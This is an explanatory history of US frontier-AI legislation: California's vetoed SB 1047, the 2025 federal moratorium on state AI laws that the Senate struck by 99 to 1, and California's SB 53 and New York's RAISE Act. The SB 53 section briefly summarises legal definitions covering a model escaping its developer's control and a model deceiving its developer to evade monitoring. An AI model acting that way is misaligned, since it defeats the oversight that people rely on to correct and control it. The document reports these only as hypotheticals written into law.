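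The sharpest dispute over the text concerned open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. If someone spent $50,000 removing such a model's safeguards, the original developer still had to take reasonable care that the altered copy would not cause critical harm, because the spending was far below the $10 million threshold. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), the state's main business lobby, claimed in its *Floor Alert* (2024) that developers would be liable for such copies whatever third parties did. That was an exaggeration, because the bill required only reasonable care, and courts were to consider how a developer's precautions compared with those of its peers. Gandhi answered that the shutdown duty covered only copies a developer controlled. But a company cannot recall weights once they are public, so a cautious lawyer might still have advised against releasing them.

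### Amendments and votes

Legislators amended the bill ten times. The Judiciary Committee's April analysis and the final text show how far it moved:

| Subject | April 2024 | Final bill |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ operations, or similar expected performance | More than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million, plus expensive fine-tuned versions |
| Main safety test | Whether the developer could rule out hazardous capabilities, certified under penalty of perjury | Reasonable care to avoid unreasonable risk |
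| Shutdown | All copies and modified versions | Only those the developer controls |
| Audits | Where appropriate | Independent and annual from 2026 |
| Oversight | A new state division with power to issue safety guidance | A nine-member board to approve regulations, with reports going to the attorney general |
| Prices | Developers and cloud companies must publish uniform prices | Dropped |

Most of these changes helped developers, and the dollar threshold exempted cheaper models entirely, but the audit rule added a burden. The Future of Life Institute had asked for mandatory independent audits in the spring, arguing that large companies should not evaluate themselves. Before the last two rounds of amendments, *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation and stressed that it required no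 license.

The bill tracker FastDemocracy lists the votes on SB 1047 in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. No one voted against the bill in its three Senate committees, and the full Senate passed it 32 to 1 on May 21. Opposition grew in the Assembly, where the last committee vote was 11 to 3. The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 on August 28, with 15 members not voting, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 30 to 9 the next day. Overriding a veto would have taken two-thirds of each chamber, or 54 votes in the Assembly.

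### Opposition in Sacramento

SB 1047 had opponents from its first hearing, on April 2, 2024. The committee listed nine, all business or trade associations, including CalChamber, TechNet and Chamber of Progress. No AI developer or venture capital firm had yet registered opposition under its own name. Meta, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz later opposed the bill, and IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill* reports objections from the nonprofit Mozilla and two open-source AI groups, Hugging Face and EleutherAI.

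Few of these opponents argued like accelerationists. Chamber of Progress came closest, dismissing the bill's scenarios as "speculative fiction". CalChamber said that efforts to promote AI safety were critical but objected to the bill's methods. It said that computing power was a poor measure of danger because a small model could do more harm than a large one. It also claimed that developers would have to prove a model safe before training it, even though they could not test it until they had trained it. Committee staff found that this misread the bill, which let a company begin training without such proof if it put safeguards in place.

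CalChamber's coalition also argued in April that the subject belonged to the federal government. It wrote that Executive Order 14110 already required reports, that federal agencies were preparing test guidelines, and that a "patchwork" of state laws would confuse developers. It wanted California to let the AI Safety Institute finish its work first. The final bill partly met this objection by directing developers to consider the institute's guidance. But that guidance was voluntary, so a state that relied on it alone would have had no rule to enforce.

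### Letters from Washington

In August several members of Congress joined the debate over SB 1047. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener on August 7 that she rarely gave California legislators her views on their bills and had not expected this one to move quickly (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She asked legislators to set the bill aside for further study, arguing that reliable tests for the harms it covered did not yet exist and that developers might stop releasing open models.

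On August 15, eight House Democrats from California, including Lofgren, went further and wrote to Governor Newsom urging him to veto the bill if it passed, a step that Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* called rare. Former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi described the bill as "well-intentioned but ill informed". Four days later, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to the speaker of the State Assembly that state legislatures should defer to Congress on this subject.

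Lofgren and her colleague Anna Eshoo reminded the speaker that they had defended California's privacy laws and its special status under the Clean Air Act against federal preemption. They argued that AI safety was different because the federal interest was substantial and only the federal government could negotiate with other countries. They also argued that a California restriction on open models would achieve little, since a developer in another state could post the same model online for Californians to download. This last point has some force for developers with no business in California, but much less for the few companies able to spend $100 million on a training run, nearly all of which want Californian customers.

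OpenAI made the fullest case for federal control in its letter of August 21. It argued that federal officials understood weapons and intelligence better than a state attorney general's office could, and that states competing for the few available experts would weaken everyone's defenses. It said states could deal with issues like deepfakes and bias in hiring. The argument about expertise is reasonable, but it supports a federal safety law, and Congress was not close to passing one. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticized what the bill did, and that he too would ideally leave the matter to Congress.

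Gandhi was surprised that members of a gridlocked Congress would try to stop a state from acting. If they thought California was the wrong place for such rules, he wrote, they should pass a federal law on the same risks and use preemption for its intended purpose. One of SB 1047's last sections already provided that the act would not apply where federal law preempted it.

The legislature still passed the bill within two weeks of the last letter. The letters may have cost it votes, as eight more senators voted no in August than in May. But by then companies had also been lobbying for months and the text had changed, so the vote count alone does not show what effect the letters had.

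### The appeal to the governor and the veto

Opponents' last chance to stop the bill in California was a veto by Governor Newsom. CalChamber (2024) asked him for one on September 6, complaining of "unrealistic guarantees" and "untenable liability risks". A second request came from groups including Chamber of Progress, NetChoice and two think tanks skeptical of regulation, R Street and TechFreedom. They complained that some of the bill's mandates went beyond the European Union's AI Act (R Street Institute, *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*).

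Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, and gave two main reasons in his message to the Senate (Newsom, 2024). He said that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security" if smaller, specialized models turned out to be as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether it was used in high-risk settings, for important decisions or with sensitive data. He wanted rules based on empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

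Newsom's first objection, that the bill missed cheap but dangerous models, was serious. State regulators could have lowered the computing threshold after 2027, but they could not have covered such models because the $100 million minimum would have stayed in the statute. His second objection, that the bill ignored the setting in which a model is used, fits this bill poorly, because a model able to help someone make a biological weapon could do so through an ordinary chatbot. Wiener complained that Newsom was faulting the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and that the governor's office had offered none of this advice while there was time to use it.

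Newsom rejected the argument that California should leave the matter to Washington. He thought the state had a role in regulating the technology's national security implications, and wrote that "a California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. His stated objection was to size thresholds, and it was very close to the one CalChamber had been making since April. But a veto message is a public justification. Newsom had warned in general terms that overregulation could put California in a "perilous position", and he may have had economic reasons that he left mostly unstated.

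### How well the sequence fits the predictions

Safety advocates pursued state and federal action together, and federal inaction did not start the turn to the states. Wiener announced his first bill when the Senate's forums were just beginning, before advocates had lost anything in Congress, which counts against the blocked-arena prediction. Federal action also helped the state bill, since SB 1047 took its 10²⁶ threshold from Biden's executive order.

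As 2024 went by without a federal statute, Congress's inaction became the main answer SB 1047's supporters gave to anyone who told them to wait. A strong federal law would probably have ended their effort, because Wiener said he would welcome one and his bill would have given way to it.

The veto was a real defeat, so it is a better test of whether the losing side moves to a new arena. Chris MacKenzie's *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto* describes how Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote to Pelosi and other members of Congress who had sought the veto. It asked them to pass national rules, starting with the parts of SB 1047 they had praised, such as whistleblower protection. The group already worked mainly in Washington, so this was not a move to a new arena. Those who had lost the fight over the bill stayed in California. In the Office of Senator Scott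 Wiener's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund promised to keep fighting in the state, and Wiener said he looked forward to dealing with the governor's experts in the next session. That work led to SB 53 in 2025.

Opponents contested the bill in the state first, which fits the following prediction. The trade associations' opposition is weak evidence for it, because CalChamber and its allies lobby in Sacramento every year. Lofgren is a better example, since she usually stayed out of debates in the state legislature and entered this one because the bill was advancing. But she favored AI safety rules in principle, so her letters are evidence of a reaction to the bill but not of an accelerationist countermovement.

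From April 2024, opponents of SB 1047 argued that California should hold back because of the federal government's role. But CalChamber did not ask Congress to override state AI laws in its floor alert, nor did OpenAI in its letter or Lofgren and Eshoo in their surviving letters. In that summer's exchanges, Wiener and Gandhi instead suggested that Congress could preempt the bill, provided it put a real safety law in its place. Their opponents needed Congress less while they could still win by persuading one governor. That approach had already failed in Colorado, where Polis signed a broad AI law in May 2024. The first major attempt in Congress to override state AI laws came in May 2025, eight months after the veto, and would not have replaced them with a federal safety standard.

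## The proposed moratorium on state AI laws and the 99–1 Senate vote, 2025

### From a pause on AI to a pause on AI laws

On May 29, 2024, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, one of the think tanks that later asked Newsom to veto SB 1047, published an essay that took the Future of Life Institute's demand for a pause and applied it to AI regulation. Some critics wanted to pause AI development, he wrote, but "the pause most needed today is on overzealous regulatory proposals". Six days later he gave the essay to Congress's Joint Economic Committee with his testimony, *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer* (2024). Tech Policy Press' *Why Both Sides Are Right and Wrong About a Moratorium* credits him with first suggesting a moratorium.

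Thierer called his proposal a "learning period" moratorium because officials would use the time to find out which problems needed new rules. It would have restricted the federal government as well as the states. Congress would have blocked any new general AI agency, licensing scheme or open-ended liability for algorithms, and would have overridden state rules that interfered with a national market. States would have kept some traditional subjects, such as education, insurance and law enforcement. Thierer cited two state measures as warnings: Colorado's AI Act, which Polis had signed twelve days earlier, and SB 1047, which was then moving through California's legislature. One of his precedents was the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, in which Congress stopped states from taxing internet access and from imposing extra taxes specifically on online commerce.

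In December 2024 a bipartisan House task force led by Obernolte and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, published a 253-page report on AI. It contained 89 recommendations, according to Iyer and Hendrix (2024) in *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report*. Matt Perault, the head of AI policy at Andreessen Horowitz, noted that the report discussed a temporary moratorium on state regulation, and he saw advantages in one. In *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership*, Perault (2025) also proposed a lasting division of labor in which the federal government would make any rules about how companies design and build models, while states would enforce their existing laws against people who misused the models.

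In February 2025 the White House asked for advice on its AI Action Plan. In its March 13 reply, OpenAI (2025) complained of 781 state AI bills introduced that year. It proposed that companies that volunteered to work with the federal government on security be protected from state rules on frontier model security, and named SB 1047 as an example. It acknowledged in a footnote that only Congress could grant that protection. OpenAI had argued in August 2024 that the federal government should handle these questions, but now it was asking for preemption outright. Google also wanted preemption, according to TechTarget's *Google, OpenAI target state laws in AI action plan*.

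On April 3 Thierer wrote to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, whose chairman, Brett Guthrie, had warned against regulating AI as California does. In *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Thierer (2025) explained why a moratorium might be easier to pass than a full federal law. He thought Congress should ideally decide exactly which state rules to override, but he doubted that members could agree, and a moratorium would let them postpone the question. He wrote that a moratorium should at least stop states from regulating the power or capabilities of frontier models. He again cited SB 1047, along with similar bills in New York, Illinois and Massachusetts. Guthrie's committee published its own proposed moratorium less than six weeks later.

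This history fits poorly with the blocked-arena prediction, because most of these organizations had been winning. R Street, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI all opposed SB 1047, and OpenAI asked for preemption less than six months after Newsom vetoed it. Colorado's law was a defeat for Thierer, but he had published an article against state and local AI rules in January 2024, before Polis signed the law. The effort of fighting in many legislatures explains the timing better. Opponents had spent most of a year defeating one frontier safety bill in California, and within months of the veto they faced similar bills in three more states.

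### The House ban

The provision changed several times in the seven weeks between its publication and its removal:

| Version | What it would have done | Length |
|---|---|---|
| House committee text, May 11, 2025 | Stop states from enforcing laws that regulate AI or automated decisions | Ten years |
| House bill, May 22 | The same, with wording about interstate commerce and an exemption for criminal penalties | Ten years |
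| Senate Commerce text, June 5 | Make a pause in enforcement a condition of receiving broadband money | Ten years |
| Cruz–Blackburn compromise, late June | Keep the funding condition but exempt more kinds of state law | Five years |

The committee's majority staff released the first text on a Sunday, two days before members were to debate it. IAPP's *House Commerce Committee floats 10-year moratorium on state-level AI enforcement* quotes the central sentence, which would have barred states and localities from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models", AI systems or automated decision systems. States could still have passed such laws, but were unlikely to do so if they could not enforce them, according to a Senate Commerce Committee document.

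Thierer had written mainly about new rules, but the House text covered laws already in force. In California alone, it would have blocked more than 20 laws signed in 2024 and threatened 30 pending bills, according to The Markup's *Congress moves to cut off states' AI regulations* (2025). The House also dropped his proposed limits on federal regulation. No state yet had a frontier safety law in force, so for safety advocates the moratorium threatened only the bills they hoped to pass next.

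The moratorium's exceptions would have let states keep laws that removed legal obstacles to AI or made it easier to use. States could also have enforced rules that applied in the same way to AI and to other systems doing a comparable job, an exception that the R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* called crucial. If a company's chatbot gave customers false prices, for example, a state could probably still have sued under a general law against deceptive practices, because that law would apply equally to an ordinary website. This exception would not have protected a law that required only AI developers to test their models or publish safety plans.

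Republicans revised the wording before the full House voted. They exempted state laws with criminal penalties. IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate* reports that a committee spokesperson connected this change to enforcing laws on child sexual abuse material. Republicans also limited the ban to AI "entered into interstate commerce", wording that the Consumer Choice Center's *A federal regulatory moratorium on state AI rules* quotes with approval. This second change probably spared very few laws, because companies sell nearly all commercial AI systems across state lines.

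Inside Global Tech reports that the committee approved its part of the budget bill by 29 votes to 24 on May 14, after rejecting an amendment by its senior Democrat, Frank Pallone, to remove the moratorium. A week later, the committee held a hearing on AI regulation. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, then tried unsuccessfully to remove the moratorium in the Rules Committee. On May 22 the full House passed the budget bill by 215 to 214, with one member voting present.

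That vote is poor evidence of House members' views on AI, because they were deciding on taxes and spending for the whole government. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for the bill and later said she had not known the moratorium was in it. While the Senate was considering the bill, she warned that she would vote no if it came back with the moratorium included, according to Erie News Now's *US Senate votes to strike controversial AI regulation moratorium*. The House had passed the bill by one vote, so leaders could not ignore her warning.

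### The case for preemption

Supporters of the moratorium complained first about conflicting state rules. Thierer wrote in his April letter that state legislators had introduced more than 900 AI bills by the end of March 2025, compared with 743 in all of 2024. The bills used terms such as "developer", "deployer" and "high-risk" in different ways, and many defined AI itself differently. A company selling software to screen job applicants might therefore have to work out its legal status separately in each state.

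Counting bills exaggerates the problem, since most never become law. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*, which was sympathetic to the moratorium's aims, put the number of state AI laws in force at nearly 100. In IAPP's *Proposed federal moratorium on US state-level AI regulation passes House committee*, Katie Fry Hester, a Democratic state senator in Maryland, replied that legislators from different states were already working together to keep their laws consistent.

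Frontier safety bills raise a different problem: a developer can often satisfy several states at once by following the strictest of them, so one state may in effect decide for the whole country. At the May hearing Thierer called this the "Sacramento Effect", by analogy with the influence of EU rules made in Brussels. The complaint is fair as a matter of representation, because Texans cannot vote for California's legislators. But Congress could end the effect at any time by passing a national safety standard, which the moratorium did not include.

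Perault made the fullest argument about small companies. He wrote that a large technology firm might have hundreds or thousands of lawyers and enough engineers to adjust its products for each state, while some startups have no full-time lawyer. This argument is strong against a law like Colorado's, which applied to many ordinary businesses that use AI in hiring or lending, but weak against SB 1047, which covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Large companies also wanted the moratorium, which was a top priority for Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strike AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025).

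Supporters also argued that the market for AI is national. Perault asked readers to imagine a messaging app that changed each time its user crossed a state border. Thierer credited the American internet industry's growth to the light federal rules of the 1990s, including the limits on internet taxes. But that precedent is much narrower than the House ban. Congress stopped certain taxes in 1998, and states went on to pass their own laws on online privacy and fraud.

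Competition with China probably mattered most to Republicans. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had released a strong reasoning model in January 2025, and OpenAI told the White House that America's lead was "not wide and is narrowing". It added that states could enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. But the same is true of federal law, so this supports lighter regulation at every level more than it supports moving regulation to Washington. State safety laws also could not have caused the lead to narrow, since none applied to frontier developers at the time. Future state laws might slow American companies down, but how much would depend on what the laws required.

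### The case against

Opponents, some of them conservatives, objected above all that Congress would remove state rules and put nothing in their place. Cochrane, in *Federal AI power grab could end state protections for kids and workers*, complained that the House bill offered no federal guardrails. In *Statement of Subcommittee Member Lori Trahan* (2025), Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, accused the committee's Republican leaders of blocking privacy legislation, whistleblower protection for technology workers and outside audits of large companies. She would work with Obernolte on a preemption bill a year later. News From The States noted that many Republicans who had supported federal AI rules in the previous Congress were now arguing for a moratorium.

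Thierer, a supporter, replied that a moratorium would not leave AI unregulated, because civil rights law, consumer protection law, product recalls and ordinary lawsuits would still apply. He is right about many harms. A landlord who uses software to reject tenants because of their race breaks the same law as one who does it in person. General laws are less useful against the dangers that worried SB 1047's sponsors, because they mostly apply after someone has been hurt, and few require a company to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it.

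An essay from AEI, a conservative think tank, went further and argued that the moratorium would put much more pressure on Congress to legislate, because members could no longer use activity in the states as a reason to put off hard decisions. This is possible, but the moratorium would also have reduced the pressure from industry. Companies facing many state laws have a strong reason to want one federal law, and they may even accept some safety duties to get it. With the state laws suspended for ten years, they would have less reason to make that concession. Congress had failed to pass a general privacy law even while companies complained about differing state ones, so neither theory gives much reason to expect quick action.

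The remaining dispute was about state authority. Hester called the states a "laboratory for democracy", and the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* argues that earlier state laws had changed business practices and given policymakers models to study. Perault used the same metaphor but wanted states to experiment in fields they had traditionally governed. Thierer thought that states regulating AI models were taking over Congress's power to regulate interstate commerce. The 2023 *Ross* decision on pork had confirmed that a state can affect commerce elsewhere without violating the Constitution. Thierer's argument was therefore mainly about how Congress ought to use its power.

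### Why the ban became a condition on broadband money

Republicans held 53 seats in the Senate and Democrats opposed the moratorium, so an ordinary bill, which in practice needs 60 votes, had almost no chance. A budget reconciliation bill needs only a simple majority, but it is subject to the Byrd rule, section 313 of the Congressional Budget Act, which lets senators remove "extraneous" provisions. A provision is extraneous if it does not change federal spending or revenue, or if its effect on the budget is merely incidental to another purpose. When a senator objects, the chair normally follows the advice of the Senate's parliamentarian, and waiving the rule takes 60 votes.

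The House does not have to follow the Byrd rule, but House Republicans knew the Senate would, so they put the ban in a section that gave the Commerce Department money to modernize federal computer systems with AI. Guthrie said they were protecting "the integrity of this project" from state laws. The connection was weak, because the ban would have applied to state laws on employers' hiring software as much as to those on federal computers. Tech Policy Press' *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws* reported that Democrats were likely to challenge the ban in the Senate.

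On June 5 the Senate Commerce Committee, under its Republican chairman Ted Cruz, released a version with a better chance of passing. It replaced the prohibition with a funding condition, under which a state that wanted money from the BEAD broadband program would have to stop enforcing its AI laws for ten years. Federal spending now depended on what states did about AI, so the provision had a direct effect on the budget. The committee called it a "temporary pause", according to IAPP's *How proposed AI enforcement moratorium cuts into US state-level powers*.

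The change weakened the measure. Reason says the condition applied to $500 million of new BEAD money, or $10 million per state if divided equally. California was unlikely to give up more than 20 laws for that. Critics feared that the condition could apply to more of the program's money, and Americans for Responsible Innovation described it simply as withholding federal broadband subsidies from states that chose to regulate AI. In *Congressional AI Moratorium Faces Legislative Hurdles as States Push Back*, MultiState expected that courts would have to decide which state laws the measure blocked.

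The House had tried to bar states from regulating AI, while the Senate was offering to pay them not to. California and New York, where frontier safety bills had the best prospects, could most easily have refused the money. The change also created new opponents, because Republican senators from rural states now had to worry about losing internet grants. Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) lists that worry and senators' wish to protect their own states' AI laws as the main Republican objections.

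### The compromise and the vote

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, became the most important of those objectors. She argued that the Senate text would undermine state laws on children's online safety and consumer privacy, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*. Over the last weekend of June, she and Cruz agreed to shorten the pause to five years and exempt some kinds of state law, including those protecting child safety and people's names, voices and likenesses.

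The exemptions did not protect a law that put an undue burden on AI systems, so a company could have argued in court that a child-safety law was too burdensome to qualify. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, said the compromise would give AI and social media companies a new shield against lawsuits and state regulation. IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through* quotes her calling it "Section 230 on steroids", after the federal law that protects online platforms from liability for what their users post.

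Blackburn abandoned the agreement on Monday, June 30, about a day after it became public. She said Congress should not block state protections until it had passed its own, such as a children's online safety law. That evening she joined Cantwell, Democratic Senator Ed Markey and Republican Senator Susan Collins in sponsoring an amendment to remove the moratorium. Cruz withdrew the compromise. According to Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1*, he blamed China, Newsom, a teachers' union leader and left-wing groups, without mentioning the many Republican state officials who also opposed it.

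The Senate voted at around 4:30 a.m. on July 1 (EPIC, *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium*, 2025), near the end of a "vote-a-rama", a long session in which senators vote on a series of amendments to a budget bill. The amendment to strike the moratorium passed by 99 votes to 1, with Cruz voting for it. The only senator against was Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who opposed the whole budget bill, so he may not have been endorsing the moratorium.

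Senators were far more divided over the moratorium than the 99–1 vote suggests. If all 47 members of the Democratic caucus voted to remove the provision, four Republicans were enough to defeat it. Blackburn and Collins had publicly committed to removing it, so the sponsors needed only two more. The vote therefore shows that at least a few Republicans rejected the moratorium, but not that all 52 who voted to remove it did. Cruz, who had written the Senate version, was one of the 52. Once the compromise had failed, its supporters could either join the majority or go on record for a losing provision that their opponents would describe as a gift to large technology companies. They also wanted to finish the bill before July 4.

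Some senators who opposed this moratorium did not oppose preemption in general. Blackburn objected to preempting state laws before Congress had passed protections of its own. Even Cantwell said, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, that the result would let senators work together on a national framework. The Center for American Progress, which attributed the defeat to the reconciliation rules, later warned against concluding that nearly all senators opposed a ban on state AI laws. The group campaigns against preemption and so has a reason to tell its allies that the danger remains, but later events supported its warning. Cruz promised to bring the proposal back, and House leaders tried unsuccessfully to put preemption into the defense bill before the end of the year.

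### Who defeated it

State officials were the largest organized group among the opponents. Inside Privacy counts legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors. The attorneys general were already campaigning by May 21, the day before the House voted, when Gorecki, Chun and Singer (2025) described their effort in *Bipartisan Coalition of State AGs Oppose Federal Effort*. These officials could oppose the moratorium without agreeing about AI, since even an attorney general who thought Colorado's law was a mistake could object to Congress stopping states from enforcing their own statutes. Republican governors were especially useful because Republican senators could not easily dismiss them as supporters of Californian regulation.

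More than 140 organizations, from universities to labor unions, signed an open letter against the moratorium. Child-safety concerns had the clearest influence on the outcome, since they were central to Blackburn's objections and Markey named children first when he explained the vote. Musicians mattered partly because Blackburn represented Tennessee, where the recording industry had an obvious interest in keeping the state's ELVIS Act. The act protects people's voices and likenesses from unauthorized use by AI, as Marketplace's *The case for a comprehensive federal law to oversee AI* (2025) explains. Populist Republicans such as Greene added to the pressure, because they distrusted large technology companies and could threaten the budget bill when it returned to the House.

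AI safety groups also took part. Americans for Responsible Innovation published its analysis of the House and Senate texts on June 6, a day after the Senate version appeared. This only weakly supports the prediction that follows, because the group was already working in Washington.

Safety advocates can claim a modest share of the credit for the moratorium's defeat. They supplied analysis and joined a large coalition, and they may have persuaded some senators in private. But the reasons the amendment's sponsors gave publicly had little to do with frontier models. Cantwell spoke of robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars, Markey of children and local communities, and Blackburn of children and privacy. Opponents would still have had the attorneys general, the governors and the senator whose change of mind ended the compromise if the safety groups had stayed out, but the safety groups would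 probably have lost without those allies.

The moratorium's breadth helped the groups that wanted frontier safety laws as much as anything they did. Thierer's minimum version would have stopped states only from regulating frontier models. It would have left alone the ELVIS Act, child-safety laws and rules on deepfakes, so most defenders of those laws would have had much less reason to fight it. Governors and attorneys general might still have objected on principle. But no state had a frontier safety law to defend, and the groups that wanted one would have had to find most of the votes against the moratorium themselves.

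## California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and later state laws

When the Senate removed the moratorium on July 1, 2025, no state had a frontier safety law, but New York and California were close. New York's legislature had passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on June 12, and California's senate had passed a narrow version of SB 53, a new bill by Scott Wiener. Each state's governor signed its bill before the end of the year. The laws mainly require companies to publish how they manage severe risks, and neither contains SB 1047's rule against releasing a dangerous model.

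### The working group and the second California bill

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked three academics to advise the state on frontier AI: Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who leads the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Li had lobbied against SB 1047, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025). The group published a draft report in March 2025 and the final version on June 17.

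Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, took no position on any bill. They argued partly from the history of tobacco and oil companies, which had misrepresented what they knew about the dangers of their products while governments were deciding whether to act. The group concluded that California should draw on AI companies' expertise but have outsiders check their safety claims, which it called "trust but verify". It recommended more public information about testing and security, legal protection for whistleblowers and for outside researchers who test models, and a system for reporting incidents.

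The report also described growing evidence of danger since the veto. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists in one test, and Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Newsom had complained that SB 1047 lacked an empirical analysis of how AI capabilities were developing. He now had one from people he had chosen, including a critic of the vetoed bill. That made it easier for him to sign a frontier AI law without appearing to reverse himself. MultiState was surprised by how closely the group's principles resembled the final version of SB 1047.

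SB 53 began mainly as a whistleblower bill, which disappointed some safety advocates. In July, shortly after the final report and the Senate's 99–1 vote, Wiener added requirements for published safety plans and incident reports, and summed up the difference from SB 1047 as "No liability." The two events were so close together that it is hard to say which influenced him more, but the new provisions closely followed the report's recommendations. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) saw the same shift from liability to transparency in New York and Michigan, and attributed it partly to the controversy over SB 1047.

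California Legislature records show that two of SB 1047's three sponsors, Encode and Economic Security California Action, backed SB 53, as did the Secure AI Project. Wiener also had the governor's advice this time. Adam Billen of Encode told a legislative hearing that the last amendments came out of negotiations with Newsom's administration, according to a CalMatters transcript.

The state senate gave SB 53 final approval on September 13 by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Support had hardly changed since the senate accepted the final version of SB 1047 by 30 to 9. Newsom had vetoed that bill, but he signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

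### What SB 53 requires

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), keeps SB 1047's threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations but counts any later training by the developer toward it. Companies that train a model above the threshold are "frontier developers". Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, are "large frontier developers" and have most of the duties. SB 1047 used the model's cost instead of the company's revenue. A startup with little revenue that spent $200 million on one training run would have faced all of SB 1047's rules, but faces only the lighter ones in SB 53.

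The law addresses "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. As in SB 1047, the definition excludes risks from information that people can readily find elsewhere.

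A large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework describes how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then adds, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it protects the model's weights from theft. It must also cover models the company uses internally, which matters because a developer may use a powerful model for months before releasing it to customers. The company must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version and its reasons for the change.

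SB 53 holds each company to the safety commitments in its own framework but does not require every company to make the same ones. A company that promised to withhold any model that could help a novice make a pathogen would violate the law if it released a model that failed the company's own test. A competitor that never made that promise could legally release a similar model, provided it described its approach truthfully. Publication may still embarrass a company whose framework is much weaker than its rivals', and legislators can use the published frameworks to see where a stricter rule might be needed.

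Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new model. Large developers must also include summaries of their risk assessments and state how much outsiders took part in those assessments. They must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most incidents on the list involve actual harm, such as a death after someone steals a model's weights. The one exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. The company must report this if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. The reports are exempt from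 public records requests, but from 2027 the office will publish an anonymized summary each year.

The whistleblower rules protect employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents when they warn the state attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers about a specific and substantial danger or a violation of the law. If an employee shows that a warning contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. SB 1047 would have covered contractors and unpaid advisers too. The working group had discussed protecting contractors and warned that it would cost more, and the legislature left them out. It also left out the legal protection for outside researchers that the group had recommended.

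The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the penalty covers and much less for the biggest. The penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller company that ignored its duties would not face these fines.

Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting rules are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer that declares it will follow the designated federal standard no longer has to report incidents to the state, but if it breaks that standard, it also violates California law. Even voluntary federal guidance could therefore become binding on a company that chose to follow it. The clause covers only incident reporting. If Congress required companies to publish safety frameworks, they would still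 have to publish one under California law, unless Congress preempted that law or California amended it.

OpenAI, Alphabet and Meta lobbied against SB 53 and claimed to prefer federal rules, while Anthropic supported it, according to Tech Brew's *What California's landmark AI law means for US tech regulation* (2025). Jessica Ji of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told the outlet she expected little change, because many of the biggest laboratories already published the information the law requires. She is probably right about their everyday practice, but the law has a larger effect because it prevents a company from quietly dropping its safety framework when a competitor gets ahead.

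### How New York's bill came to resemble California's

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored the RAISE Act. The version that passed in June 2025 was closer to SB 1047. It covered developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train, gave them 72 hours to report an incident, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Penalties could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

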